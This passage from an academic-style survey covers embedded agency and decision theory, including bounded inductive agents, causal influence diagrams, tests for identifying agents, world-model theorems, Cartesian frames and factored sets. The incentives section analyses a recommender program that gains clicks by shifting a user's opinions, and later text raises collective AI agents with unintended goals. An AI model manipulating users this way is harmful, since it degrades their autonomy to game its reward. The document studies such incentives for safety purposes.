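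Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns policies. Suppose the agent learns a secret bit that a much more powerful predictor doesn't yet know. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1. But the agent learns to take the $10 every time, because it gains nothing by taking the $5 when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1 it can't affect what it would have done had the bit been 0. An updateless agent would use its prior to find the best policy. A logical inductor's beliefs change as it computes, and Garrabrant knows of no earlier set of beliefs that could serve as that prior.

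### Judging advice by its results

The wealthy trader does harm because it can make claims about an action the agent doesn't take. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) removes such claims. Its agent faces a series of decision problems. In each round, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define rewards for the options the agent didn't choose.

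The agent considers a set of hypotheses, for example all those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- It doesn't overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- It covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its advice, and the hypothesis's record on those tests must fall without limit.

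The record is the sum, over all tests, of the reward received minus the reward promised. The agent may therefore ignore an attractive promise indefinitely only if it has good evidence that the hypothesis overpromises.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Hypotheses bid for control of each decision, and none may bid more than its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that overestimates its rewards loses wealth. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance that grows without limit over time, so even a poor one eventually gets another chance. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent's overestimation small.

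The theory gives the right answer for the two bills. Count the $10 as a reward of 1 and the $5 as 0.5. One hypothesis always recommends the $10 and promises a reward of 1. The agent receives that reward whenever it tests the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's record never falls. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely many times, so the agent's own estimate must be 1 in all but finitely many rounds. Because the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must approach 1, which requires taking the $10 in nearly every round.

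The same argument covers a problem that has no consistent solution for an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. If such an agent knew which option it would choose, it would prefer the other one. A boundedly rational inductive agent tests the second option, always gets 0, and settles on the first. It doesn't matter that the second option would have paid 1 in the rounds when the agent didn't take it.

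Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that yields at least a certain reward whenever it is taken, the agent's average reward will be at least that high in the long run. A similar result holds for options whose rewards look random to the agent, so it learns to value a bet on a distant binary digit of π at 0.5. Two such agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other can also settle on cooperation, but this isn't guaranteed.

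The agents mostly choose in line with EDT, and they learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. This requires the million to be there whenever the agent takes one box, so the predictor has to foresee even the choices that the agent makes as tests. The theory is limited to maximising reward in the current round, and its guarantees of good behaviour hold only in the long run, so it gives no guidance on a single bet on the 10^100th digit of π. The agent must also test every hypothesis infinitely often. These tests are a form of exploration, though they needn't be random, and they sometimes involve bad actions, which is dangerous when some of those actions are irreversible.

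Oesterheld and colleagues considered maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities instead, but rejected this because of the problem with untaken actions. Choosing randomly would solve that problem, but they don't think rationality should require an agent to randomise.

### Are the counterfactuals only stipulated?

The right answer to the five-and-ten problem is obvious from outside. Demski and Garrabrant say this is because whoever describes the problem has already left a gap for the agent, which settles in advance what counts as "the agent did otherwise". A sceptic can conclude that there is no fact about what would have happened if this deterministic program had returned 10, only the describer's choice. One commenter on the forum version adds that an agent who took a different bill would be a different agent, so an agent that already knows it takes the $10 has no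 reason to consider taking the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant accept that counterfactuals may be the agent's own invention, but deny that this removes the puzzle, because "there is *something* intelligent agents do, in the real world, to make decisions", and nobody has described it precisely. A person who knows that she will take the $10 may have absurd ideas about taking the $5, such as that she would have to be blind to do it. This does no harm, because she still takes the $10. The formal agent has an equally absurd idea about taking the $10, so it always takes the $5 and ends up $5 worse off.

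This reply seems right that the choice between sets of counterfactuals is not arbitrary. Even if no fact makes one set true, an agent that uses one set leaves with $10 and an agent that uses another leaves with $5. But the reply shows only that agents need some good way to compare options, not that they need a theory of what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. Boundedly rational inductive agents support the sceptic on this point, because they compare options using only rewards they have actually received. They can do so only because they face similar decisions repeatedly. An agent that gets one chance at a new kind of problem has no such record, and must still form some view of the action it won't take.

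## Defining agents in causal terms, and what they must know about causes

Every decision problem discussed so far has specified its agent in advance. Outside thought experiments, we have to work out which parts of a system make choices and what those choices are meant to achieve. Causal models suggest a way to test this experimentally. They can also be used to prove how much an agent must know about causes to choose well.

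### Decisions, chances and utilities in one diagram

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for an agent's choices, utility nodes for what it is trying to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent observes that variable before choosing. Chance and utility nodes have equations, as in any structural causal model, but a decision node has none until the agent adopts a policy. The policy serves as that node's equation, and the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model.

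Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better choices. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them the other way round, to predict what a system will do if its designers train it to maximise a given utility. One of their examples is a program that recommends posts to a user and tries to get clicks:

posts → opinion → clicks

posts → clicks

Here "posts" is the decision, "opinion" is a chance node and "clicks" is the utility. The designers want the program to match posts to the user's interests, but they don't want it to change her opinions to get more clicks.

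Suppose that she starts out moderate, that political posts make her extreme, and that apolitical posts leave her as she is. Her probability of clicking might be:

| | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical posts | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Political posts | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The program does best by showing political posts, which get a click with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. If it showed the user political posts but she had the opinion she would have had after apolitical ones, she would click with probability only 0.3. This is a nested counterfactual, because it gives one variable the value it would have had under a different intervention. The drop from 0.6 to 0.3 shows that the program gets its clicks through her opinion. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. A diagram allows such an incentive on a variable if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that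 variable to the utility.

A farmer would benefit greatly from controlling the rain, but she has no incentive of this kind because nothing she does affects it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains that incentives are limited to what the agent can affect because they are supposed to predict behaviour. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises an earlier definition for including events that the agent can't bring about.

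The diagrams also show what a decision responds to. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, which affects her education and, in turn, her grades. Gender affects none of these, so the best predictor has no reason to respond to it. But the predictor may respond to race through the high school, even though it never observes race directly. If the university stops telling the predictor which school an applicant attended, the predictor can no longer respond to race.

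### Systems that would have acted differently

These predictions depend on the nodes being labelled correctly. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test for assigning the labels. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a valve would, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Orseau and colleagues had earlier proposed calling something an agent if assuming that it has a goal allows a shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition depends only on what the system actually does, so the rock might count as an agent. The definition also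 fails for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the description of its behaviour can't be made any shorter.

"Discovering Agents" illustrates its test for agents with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse goes left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9.

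direction → position → cheese

The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it tries to go right and 0.30 if it tries to go left, so it goes right.

An experimenter who doesn't know which of the three variables is a decision can find out from a mechanised causal graph, in which each variable has a mechanism that she can change. The mechanism of "direction" is the mouse's decision rule, that of "position" is the slipperiness of the ice, and that of "cheese" includes where the cheese usually is. She proceeds as follows:

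1. She changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and looks for a response. If she usually puts the cheese on the left, the mouse learns to go left. If she makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, it also learns to go left. The ice doesn't respond to anything.
2. She checks whether the mouse cares about position for its own sake, by making the chance of cheese the same in every square. The mouse now ignores changes in the ice, so position mattered only as a means. The cheese has no further effects in the graph to remove, so the mouse's response to it still stands.
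3. She checks whether the mouse was responding because of what its choice brings about. If its direction no longer affects its position, it stops responding to where the cheese is.

She concludes that direction is a decision node, cheese is a utility node and position is a chance node. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the correct diagram under certain assumptions, mainly that agents choose optimally after every change and always break ties in the same way, and that the experimenter can make each variable any deterministic function of its parents. An experiment on real mice will meet these assumptions only roughly.

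The mouse must also be able to discover each change, so the experimenter puts it in the grid many times with the change in place and records what it does once it has finished learning. A change made for a single trial would come too late to affect the mouse's rule.

In the resulting graph, an arrow runs from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule, although the mouse makes that decision before it reaches the cheese. Kenton and colleagues connect this to Garrabrant's idea that agents are ways for the future to influence the past, through the agents' models of the future.

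### Thermostats, reflexes and trained programs

A thermostat turns on a heater when a room gets cold. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on in cold rooms, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of most programs trained by trial and error, because the training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is frozen and usually won't adapt.

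Evolved reflexes appear to be a similar case. You pull your hand away from a hot stove before you think about it. If pulling away made burns worse, your hand would still jerk back the next time. Over many generations, though, natural selection would probably favour people with a different reflex. By the same reasoning, the reflex alone is not an agent, but the reflex together with the selection that produced it could be one. The utility node would then be reproduction, since selection wouldn't favour a reflex that prevented burns but left people with fewer children.

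Many people will be reluctant to call natural selection an agent, because it has no foresight and is too slow and too dependent on accidents to satisfy the assumption of optimal choice. Whether a system meets the definition depends on how long the experimenter waits. A person who hears that the stove is wired oddly can adapt in seconds, a mouse needs many trials, and a reflex needs thousands of years. Within a single trial, none of them will adapt to a change they don't know about. Kenton and colleagues accept that one often has to include the creation process, and regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This seems reasonable for thermostats, but it means that one can't say whether something is an agent without specifying the system's boundary and the time it has to adapt.

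The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If she leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its utility. If she leaves out the direction the mouse chooses, its position will look like a decision.

The test can expose errors in the incentive analysis. To stop a program from manipulating a user's opinions, Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of her original opinion. In their diagram, no path runs from the posts through her later opinion to the predicted clicks, so the program seems to have no incentive to change that opinion. Kenton and colleagues reply that engineers would normally build the model from past users' clicks. If users reacted differently to posts, the model would change, and so would the program's policy. By the adaptation test, the program may therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed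 way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the incentive analysis is reliable only if no mechanism other than the agents' decision rules depends on another mechanism.

The procedure wrongly treats a robot and a human as a single agent if they share a utility, even when only the human knows what they both want. It can also miss an agent whose decision affects its payoff only through other agents' policies. Suppose Ann's choice determines Ben's payoff, and Ben's choice determines Ann's payoff. Ann's decision rule can influence Ben's rule, and through it her own payoff, but her choice has no effect on her payoff once Ben's rule is fixed, so the procedure labels her choice as a chance node. Ann's position is much like that of an agent in Newcomb's problem, whose decision rule affects whether the million is in the box although her choice does not. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents don't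 exploit this kind of influence, which excludes the updateless agents that would.

### What an adaptable agent has to know

The mouse finds new policies by trial and error, but an agent that adapts as soon as it is told of a change needs to know something about how the change will affect what it cares about. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if such an agent can adapt to enough changes, a complete causal model of the variables relevant to its utility can be recovered from its behaviour.

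Their theorem has these premises:

- The agent makes one decision, and the decision affects no other variable that influences the utility.
- The agent is told how the environment has changed, and it has a good policy for every change in a large set. The set includes fixing any variable at any value, changing its value by a rule that ignores the other variables, and choosing among such interventions at random.
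- The best policy is not the same for every probability distribution over the environment.
- Whoever extracts the model knows the utility function and which variables there are, including all common causes.

The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent decides whether to insure a stranger against cancer. The insurance costs 10 and pays 40 if the stranger gets cancer, so it is worth buying if the probability of cancer is above 0.25. We don't know what causes cancer, but we can watch the agent. (The true figures are those of the smoking lesion, where cancer has a probability of 0.5 with the lesion and 0.05 without.)

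First we tell the agent that nobody has the lesion any more, and it declines. Then we describe a lottery. With probability q an intervention removes the stranger's lesion, and otherwise an intervention gives him cancer. The probability of cancer is now 1 − 0.95q. The agent buys the insurance when q is low and declines when q is above 0.789. Since we know that it switches when the probability of cancer is 0.25, we can work backwards:

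P(cancer | do(no lesion)) = 1 − 0.75/0.789 ≈ 0.05

To find the probability of cancer with the lesion, we mix an intervention that gives the stranger a lesion with one that prevents cancer. The agent switches at q = 0.5, so the probability is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. This differs from the probability without the lesion, 0.05, so the lesion affects cancer and the graph must have an arrow from the lesion to cancer. If we repeat the procedure without intervening on the lesion, we get an overall cancer probability of 0.14. The probability of the lesion must then be (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.5 − 0.05) = 0.2. We have now recovered both the graph and its probabilities from the agent's choices about insurance.

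The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the variables that directly affect the utility to their causes, and then to the causes of those causes. It covers every variable that influences the utility, whether or not the agent observes it. Smoking would be included only if the agent could see, before deciding, whether the stranger smoked, because smoking would then influence the payoff through the decision.

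The theorem holds for "almost all" problems, meaning that it excludes finely tuned exceptions. For example, if a variable changes only the spread of the payoffs and not their average, choices based on expected utility will not reveal its effect.

Real agents make mistakes, and their regret, δ, is the expected utility they lose compared with the best policy. If the agent's regret in the insurance example can be as high as 1, it may switch anywhere between a cancer probability of 0.225 and one of 0.275, so our estimate of 0.05 could instead be anywhere between about 0.02 and 0.08. If its regret is at most 0.1, the estimate will be between 0.047 and 0.053. Richens and Everitt prove that in general the error shrinks in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and disappears when the agent is optimal. With some regret, weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Conversely, they prove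 that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out low-regret policies for these changes, and for other utilities in the same environment.

### How much the theorem shows

Richens and Everitt present their result as a more precise version of the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, often summarised as saying that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it. They point out that the 1970 theorem establishes only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial.

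Richens and Everitt claim that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model, but they prove only that the agent's policy determines one, so that an observer could extract it. An enormous table listing the right choice for every possible change would satisfy the theorem, although nothing in it would look like a graph. The premise about changes is also very strong, because an agent that responds well when told about any intervention on any variable can already answer many questions at the second level of Pearl's hierarchy. It is still surprising that choices about a single payoff reveal all the causal relations behind it, including those between hidden variables. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to need correspondingly less causal knowledge.

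The premise that the decision doesn't affect the rest of the environment matters most for embedded agents. It holds for an agent that classifies pictures or buys insurance for strangers, but not for an embedded agent like Emmy or for the mouse, whose choice affects its position and so whether it gets the cheese. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove the premise, since they use it mainly to simplify the proofs.

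Embedded agents raise two further problems that removing it wouldn't solve. The theorem's interventions change the environment but leave the agent's decision-making alone, apart from hiding some of its observations. But a change to Emmy's surroundings could also damage Emmy herself. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of the environment's variables are the same whatever policy the agent adopts. This fails in Newcomb's problem, where the prediction depends on the policy.

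### Agents whose actions change the environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem for agents whose actions do affect the environment. The agent sees the complete state of a finite environment and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to a new state with a fixed probability. The agent has to achieve many goals in one unchanging environment, rather than adapt to many changes with a single utility. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's probability of achieving any goal up to that depth must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

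The proof again relies on making the agent choose. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes turns on a lamp. An observer could give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two incompatible ways, by betting that the lamp will come on at most 20 times in 100 presses or by betting that it will come on more often. The bet it chooses shows which it can more easily win. By varying the number 20, the observer can estimate how likely the lamp is to come on. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the error of the estimate is at most

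√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.06 for goals of depth 101 and 0.006 for goals of depth 10,001. Even an agent that fails often must therefore have an accurate model if it can pursue very long sequences of goals. Its model can still be badly wrong about rare events, since an error of 0.006 is large compared with a probability of 0.001.

For agents that care only about the next state, however, Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal behaviour puts no useful limits on the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

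The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal models, because the world is its own best model. The 2025 theorem counts against this for agents with long-term goals, but only in the same limited sense as before, that an observer could extract a model from the policy. This model shows only how each action changes the state as a whole, whereas the earlier theorem recovers the arrows between individual variables, some of which the agent never sees.

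The later theorem therefore removes the premise that was most awkward for embedded agents, but it adds the premise that the agent observes the complete state of its world, which Emmy is too small to do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with incomplete observations. The agent in the 2025 theorem is still dualistic, like Alexei, because its own workings are not part of the state.

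### When a group counts as one agent

A causal game is a causal influence diagram for several agents, each with its own decision and utility nodes. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, the agents are a worker and a firm. The worker gains 5 from getting a job, but loses 1 by going to university if hard-working and 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. If the firm hires all graduates and no one else, everyone will go to university, because even lazy people gain 5 − 2 = 3. If a proportion p of workers are hard-working, hiring a graduate is then worth 3p − 2(1 − p) and rejecting one is worth −p, so the firm should hire graduates when p is above 1/3. Each side's best rule depends on the other's, so the mechanised graph has arrows in both directions between the two rules. Mechanised graphs allow such cycles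 among mechanisms, but not among ordinary variables.

Sometimes several agents behave like one. A common type of learning program combines an actor, which tries to choose the action with the highest predicted reward, and a critic, which tries to predict each action's reward accurately. Neither is trying to maximise the real reward, but the program as a whole does so when the critic's predictions are accurate.

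A modeller who draws only the critic as an agent will conclude that the program has no incentive to influence the world. Kenton and colleagues' procedure avoids this mistake by identifying both the actor and the critic as agents. They also drew a simpler diagram, in which a single agent chooses an action to get reward, but did not explain in general when such a simplification is legitimate.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what it does. Formally, there must be a simpler causal game in which one agent replaces the group, and this game must be a valid causal abstraction of the detailed one, which roughly means that interventions have matching effects in both games. The actor and critic pass this test. The members of a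 group need no leader or common aim, so a market of buyers and sellers could qualify in principle. Jørgensen and colleagues also use the framework to measure how far different voting systems turn a set of voters into a single agent. They worry that several harmless AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has.

Under this definition, anything with constant utility is an agent, even a rock, because every behaviour is equally good for it. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs in at least two situations. This condition excludes the rock, as does Kenton and colleagues' definition.

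Whether a group counts as a collective agent can also depend on what "rational" means. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly require each agent to choose a best response to everyone else's policies, but they show that some groups that don't qualify by that standard do by another. In the twins' game, twins that follow CDT both defect, so treating them as one agent that wants the highest total leads to the wrong prediction. That prediction is right for twins that follow FDT, which cooperate. But treating FDT twins as one agent would also fail if the payoffs changed so that the highest total required one twin to cooperate and the other to defect, because identical deterministic programs with the same input can't do different things.

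## Deriving causal variables and the agent's boundary

Kenton and colleagues' test for agents gives different results if the experimenter leaves out a variable. Like every other method described so far, it starts from variables a modeller has chosen. An embedded agent has no modeller to choose its variables or draw its boundary with the rest of the world. Researchers have tried to derive these things from more basic ones: causes from decisions, inputs and outputs from an agent's options, and order in time from probabilities.

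### Causes defined by decisions

In the mid-1990s, Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, defined causes using only acts, consequences and states of the world, three notions they took from Savage. If a smoker is deciding whether to quit, and cancer is the only consequence that matters, there are four possible states:

| State | If she continues | If she quits |
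|---|---|---|
| Smoking harms her | gets cancer | stays healthy |
| Healthy either way | stays healthy | stays healthy |
| Ill either way | gets cancer | gets cancer |
| Smoking protects her | stays healthy | gets cancer |

These states play much the same role as Lewis's dependency hypotheses. The decision-maker can never observe which state is actual, because she can't both continue and quit.

A variable is unresponsive to a decision if, in every state the agent considers possible, it has the same value whatever she does. Someone who blames the lesion for cancer thinks only two states are possible, one in which she gets cancer whether or not she smokes and one in which she doesn't get it either way, so cancer is unresponsive to smoking for her. For anyone who thinks smoking might do harm, cancer responds to the decision, and the decision is a cause of it.

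The definition also covers causes that nobody chooses directly. Suppose a doctor recommends a treatment or advises against it, and the patient then takes it or doesn't, and recovers or doesn't. Each recommendation has four possible results, and a state specifies the result of each recommendation, so there are 4² = 16 conceivable states. The doctor rules out the four in which her recommendation changes whether the patient recovers without changing whether he takes the treatment. In the other twelve, the recommendation affects recovery only if it also affects whether he takes the treatment, so taking the treatment is a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation. In general, the causes of X are a minimal set of variables such that X never differs between two acts unless some variable in the set also differs.

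For Heckerman and Shachter, whether one variable causes another depends on the decision being considered. Someone may believe that changing a person's chromosomes at conception would change their risk of breast cancer, but that surgery at birth to change their sex would not. Sex is then a cause of breast cancer with respect to the decision about chromosomes, but not the decision about surgery. Heckerman and Shachter think it makes no sense in this situation to say simply that sex causes breast cancer.

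They also use decisions to define interventions, which Pearl takes as basic. Suppose you give a man a large sum of money and tell him it is stolen. This is an intervention on his wealth alone if he doesn't care how he gets rich, but otherwise it also affects his happiness directly. So you have to know what causes his happiness before you can say which kind of intervention the gift is. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994), an earlier version of their theory, calls the approach the reverse of Pearl's and acknowledges that it is better for modelling actions than for explaining what causation is.

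In this theory, decisions have no causes because they are under the decision-maker's control, which is a problem for anyone who also wants to explain decisions causally. Kenton and colleagues identify a decision by how it responds to interventions, but if an intervention is itself a kind of decision, the two definitions are circular. For any particular agent, we can avoid the circularity by taking someone else's point of view. To the experimenter, the mouse's direction is a variable that responds to her decision about where to put the cheese. But her own decisions are then unexplained, and explaining them requires another decision-maker. An agent that wants to model the whole world, including itself, eventually has no outside decision-maker whose point of view it can take.

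The theory doesn't help with Newcomb's problem either. Heckerman and Shachter prove that a variable that is unresponsive to a decision is also probabilistically independent of it. Two-boxers think the contents of the opaque box are unresponsive to the choice but correlated with it, which the theorem rules out. (The converse doesn't hold. If you bet on a fair coin, whether you win responds to your bet, but your chance of winning is one half either way.) The definitions also depend on the agent's answers to questions such as "Would the million be there whichever I chose?" Heckerman and Shachter assume such questions are easy to answer. That is reasonable for the doctor, but followers of CDT and FDT give opposite answers about the million.

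### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant proposed starting from an agent's options. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that gives a possible world, a·e, for each pair. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a set of slides, uses an agent who may carry an umbrella:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

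This table resembles an ordinary decision table, but its entries are worlds instead of payoffs, and it has no probabilities or built-in inputs and outputs. Garrabrant derives counterparts of inputs and outputs from the table, treating any property of the world as the set of worlds that have it.

The counterpart of an output is something the agent can control:

- She can ensure a set S of worlds if some a in A gives a world in S for every e in E. In the table, this means that some row lies entirely inside S.
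- She can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S.
- She controls S if she can both ensure it and prevent it.

Here she controls whether she has an umbrella, {ur, us}. She can ensure that she has an umbrella or it is sunny, {ur, us, ns}, by taking the umbrella, but she can't prevent this, because it may be sunny. She can neither ensure nor prevent rain.

The counterpart of an input is something the agent can observe. She can observe S if, for any two of her options, she also has an option that gives the same world as one of them whenever the result is in S, and the same world as the other whenever it isn't. In the table above she can't observe rain, because she has no option of taking the umbrella only if it rains. If she looks out of the window first, the frame gains two rows:

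| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella only in rain | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only in sun | nr | us |

She can now observe whether it rains. She also controls {ur, ns}, the set of worlds in which she has an umbrella if and only if it rains. The frame represents her knowledge of the weather only by giving her more options.

Garrabrant proves that an agent can't both observe and control the same thing, provided the environment has at least one option. If she can observe S, every column lies entirely inside or entirely outside S. But if she controls S, one row lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside, so every column contains worlds of both kinds. "Observe" here means being able to make one's choice depend on something. A person can see her own umbrella, but she can't observe it in this sense, because she can't make her choice about the umbrella depend on whether she will have it.

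The theorem helps describe Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If the agent's options are the four rules and the predictor is perfect, she can ensure that the second box is full by adopting a rule of taking only that box if she sees it full, and prevent this by adopting a rule of taking both boxes if she sees it full. Because she controls whether the box is full, she can't observe this in Garrabrant's sense, even though she can see inside it. If her options are instead the acts available after she sees the million, the frame is different and every world in it contains the million. CDT uses this frame, whereas updateless theories use the frame of rules.

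### One set of worlds, several agents

The same worlds can have many frames. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* points out that swapping the rows and columns makes the weather the agent and the person its environment. The choice of frame matters more in the twin dilemma, where one program runs on two computers. There are four worlds, CC, CD, DC and DD, with the first computer's move written first. If the agent is what happens in the first computer, the frame is

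| | Second computer cooperates | Second computer defects |
|---|---|---|
| First computer cooperates | CC | CD |
| First computer defects | DC | DD |

If the agent is the program, wherever it runs, the environment has only one option:

| | Environment |
|---|---|
| Program cooperates | CC |
| Program defects | DD |

An agent in one computer controls only its own move, while the program controls whether both cooperate. CDT's argument for defecting relies on the larger table, and FDT's argument for cooperating relies on the smaller one.

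The paper *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines operations that turn one frame into another. For example, a team that chooses both computers' moves has all four worlds as options. If the team hands the second computer's move over to the environment, which the paper calls externalising, the result is the frame for the first computer. If the team instead commits to making both moves the same, it has the program's two options. The same operations describe how a department is part of a company, and how a person differs before and after making a promise.

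Frames can also include worlds in which the agent never exists. Garrabrant adds a meteor that strikes before the umbrella's owner is born. Every row then includes the meteor world, so she can no longer ensure that she has an umbrella, and she controls nothing. She can still ensure that, if no meteor strikes, she has an umbrella.

The framework describes what an agent could do, but not what it should do. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild list probabilities over environments as future work and suggest adding utilities as well. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends frames to several agents and considers what one agent can bring about, given its confidence that the others will behave in certain ways. Within each frame, the agent still chooses freely and is separate from its environment, like a dualistic agent. Researchers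 can use Cartesian frames to state precisely where the boundary lies and to compare different boundaries, but the frames don't specify which boundary an embedded agent should use.

### Order in time from two bits

AXRP's podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) introduces Garrabrant's next framework with a game of chess. One player's move depends on her guess about her opponent's reply, and the reply depends on her move. The framework aims to model such dependencies without treating belief or agency as basic.

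Pearl showed how to infer causal order from statistical data and a given list of variables. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) objects that the list may be wrong, as when a doctor misidentifies a symptom. He instead considers every variable that can be defined on the possible outcomes. Many of these are functions of one another, and causal graphs handle such variables badly, so he replaces the graph with a factorisation.

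Two bits have four possible outcomes, 00, 01, 10 and 11. A variable is any way of dividing these outcomes into groups. X is the first bit, so it separates {00, 01} from {10, 11}. Y is the second bit. Z is the exclusive-or of the two, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, so it separates {01, 10} from {00, 11}.

A factorisation is a set of variables, none of them constant, such that picking one value for each always leaves exactly one outcome. The four outcomes have four factorisations: {X, Y}, {X, Z}, {Y, Z}, and a single variable with four values. The set {X, Y, Z} is not a factorisation, because no outcome has X = 0, Y = 0 and Z = 1. Given a factorisation, Garrabrant defines:

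- **History:** the history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that together determine it.
- **Orthogonality:** two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- **Time:** one variable is before another if its history is part of the other's history, and strictly before if the other's history also contains something more.

Under {X, Z}, the history of X is just X, and the history of Z is just Z. The history of Y contains both, because Y is the exclusive-or of X and Z. So X is strictly before Y. Under {X, Y}, X and Y are orthogonal and neither is before the other.

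Probabilities can show which factorisation is right. Garrabrant proves that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. Suppose X is a bit that someone sends over a noisy line and Y is the bit that arrives, so that Z records whether there was an error:

| X (sent) | Y (received) | Z (error) | Probability |
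|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 |

The sent bit X and the received bit Y are correlated, since Y is 1 with probability 0.2 if X is 0 and with probability 0.8 if X is 1. A graph over these two variables can't show which came first, because X → Y and Y → X fit the probabilities equally well. Let Z be whether the two bits differ. Z is independent of X, because the error rate is 20% whichever bit was sent. It is not independent of Y, because 37% of received 1s are errors and only 10% of received 0s are. If the independence of X and Z is not a coincidence, {X, Z} is the only one of the four factorisations that fits, and X is strictly before Y.

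The conclusion holds even if there are hidden factors missing from the table. Let h(X) denote the history of X. Y and Z together determine X, so everything in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(Z). X and Z are orthogonal, so h(X) and h(Z) share no factors, and all of h(X) must be in h(Y). By the same argument, all of h(Z) is in h(Y). Z is not constant, so h(Z) contains at least one factor, which is in h(Y) but not in h(X).

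Someone who had considered errors in the recording could have drawn the ordinary graph X → Y ← Z and inferred the same order from it. Garrabrant's method has the advantage that nobody has to think of Z, because it covers every variable that can be defined on the four outcomes.

The inference assumes that independence is not a coincidence, but sometimes it is. With two fair coins, each coin is independent of their exclusive-or. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, contrast this with the independence of the two coins, which holds however biased they are. A slight bias in the second coin makes the first coin and the exclusive-or dependent. (Their text puts the bias in the first coin, but that would leave the first coin and the exclusive-or independent.) With fair coins, then, no order can be inferred from the probabilities.

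### A gas and its temperature

*Factored space models* restates this framework and applies it to descriptions of one system at different levels of detail. Take a gas with only two particles, whose temperature is the average of their energies. A thermometer shows the temperature plus some random noise. Three things are true:

- Given the temperature, the energies tell us nothing more about the reading.
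- Given the energies, the temperature tells us nothing more about the reading, because the energies already determine it.
- The energies and the temperature together do tell us something about the reading.

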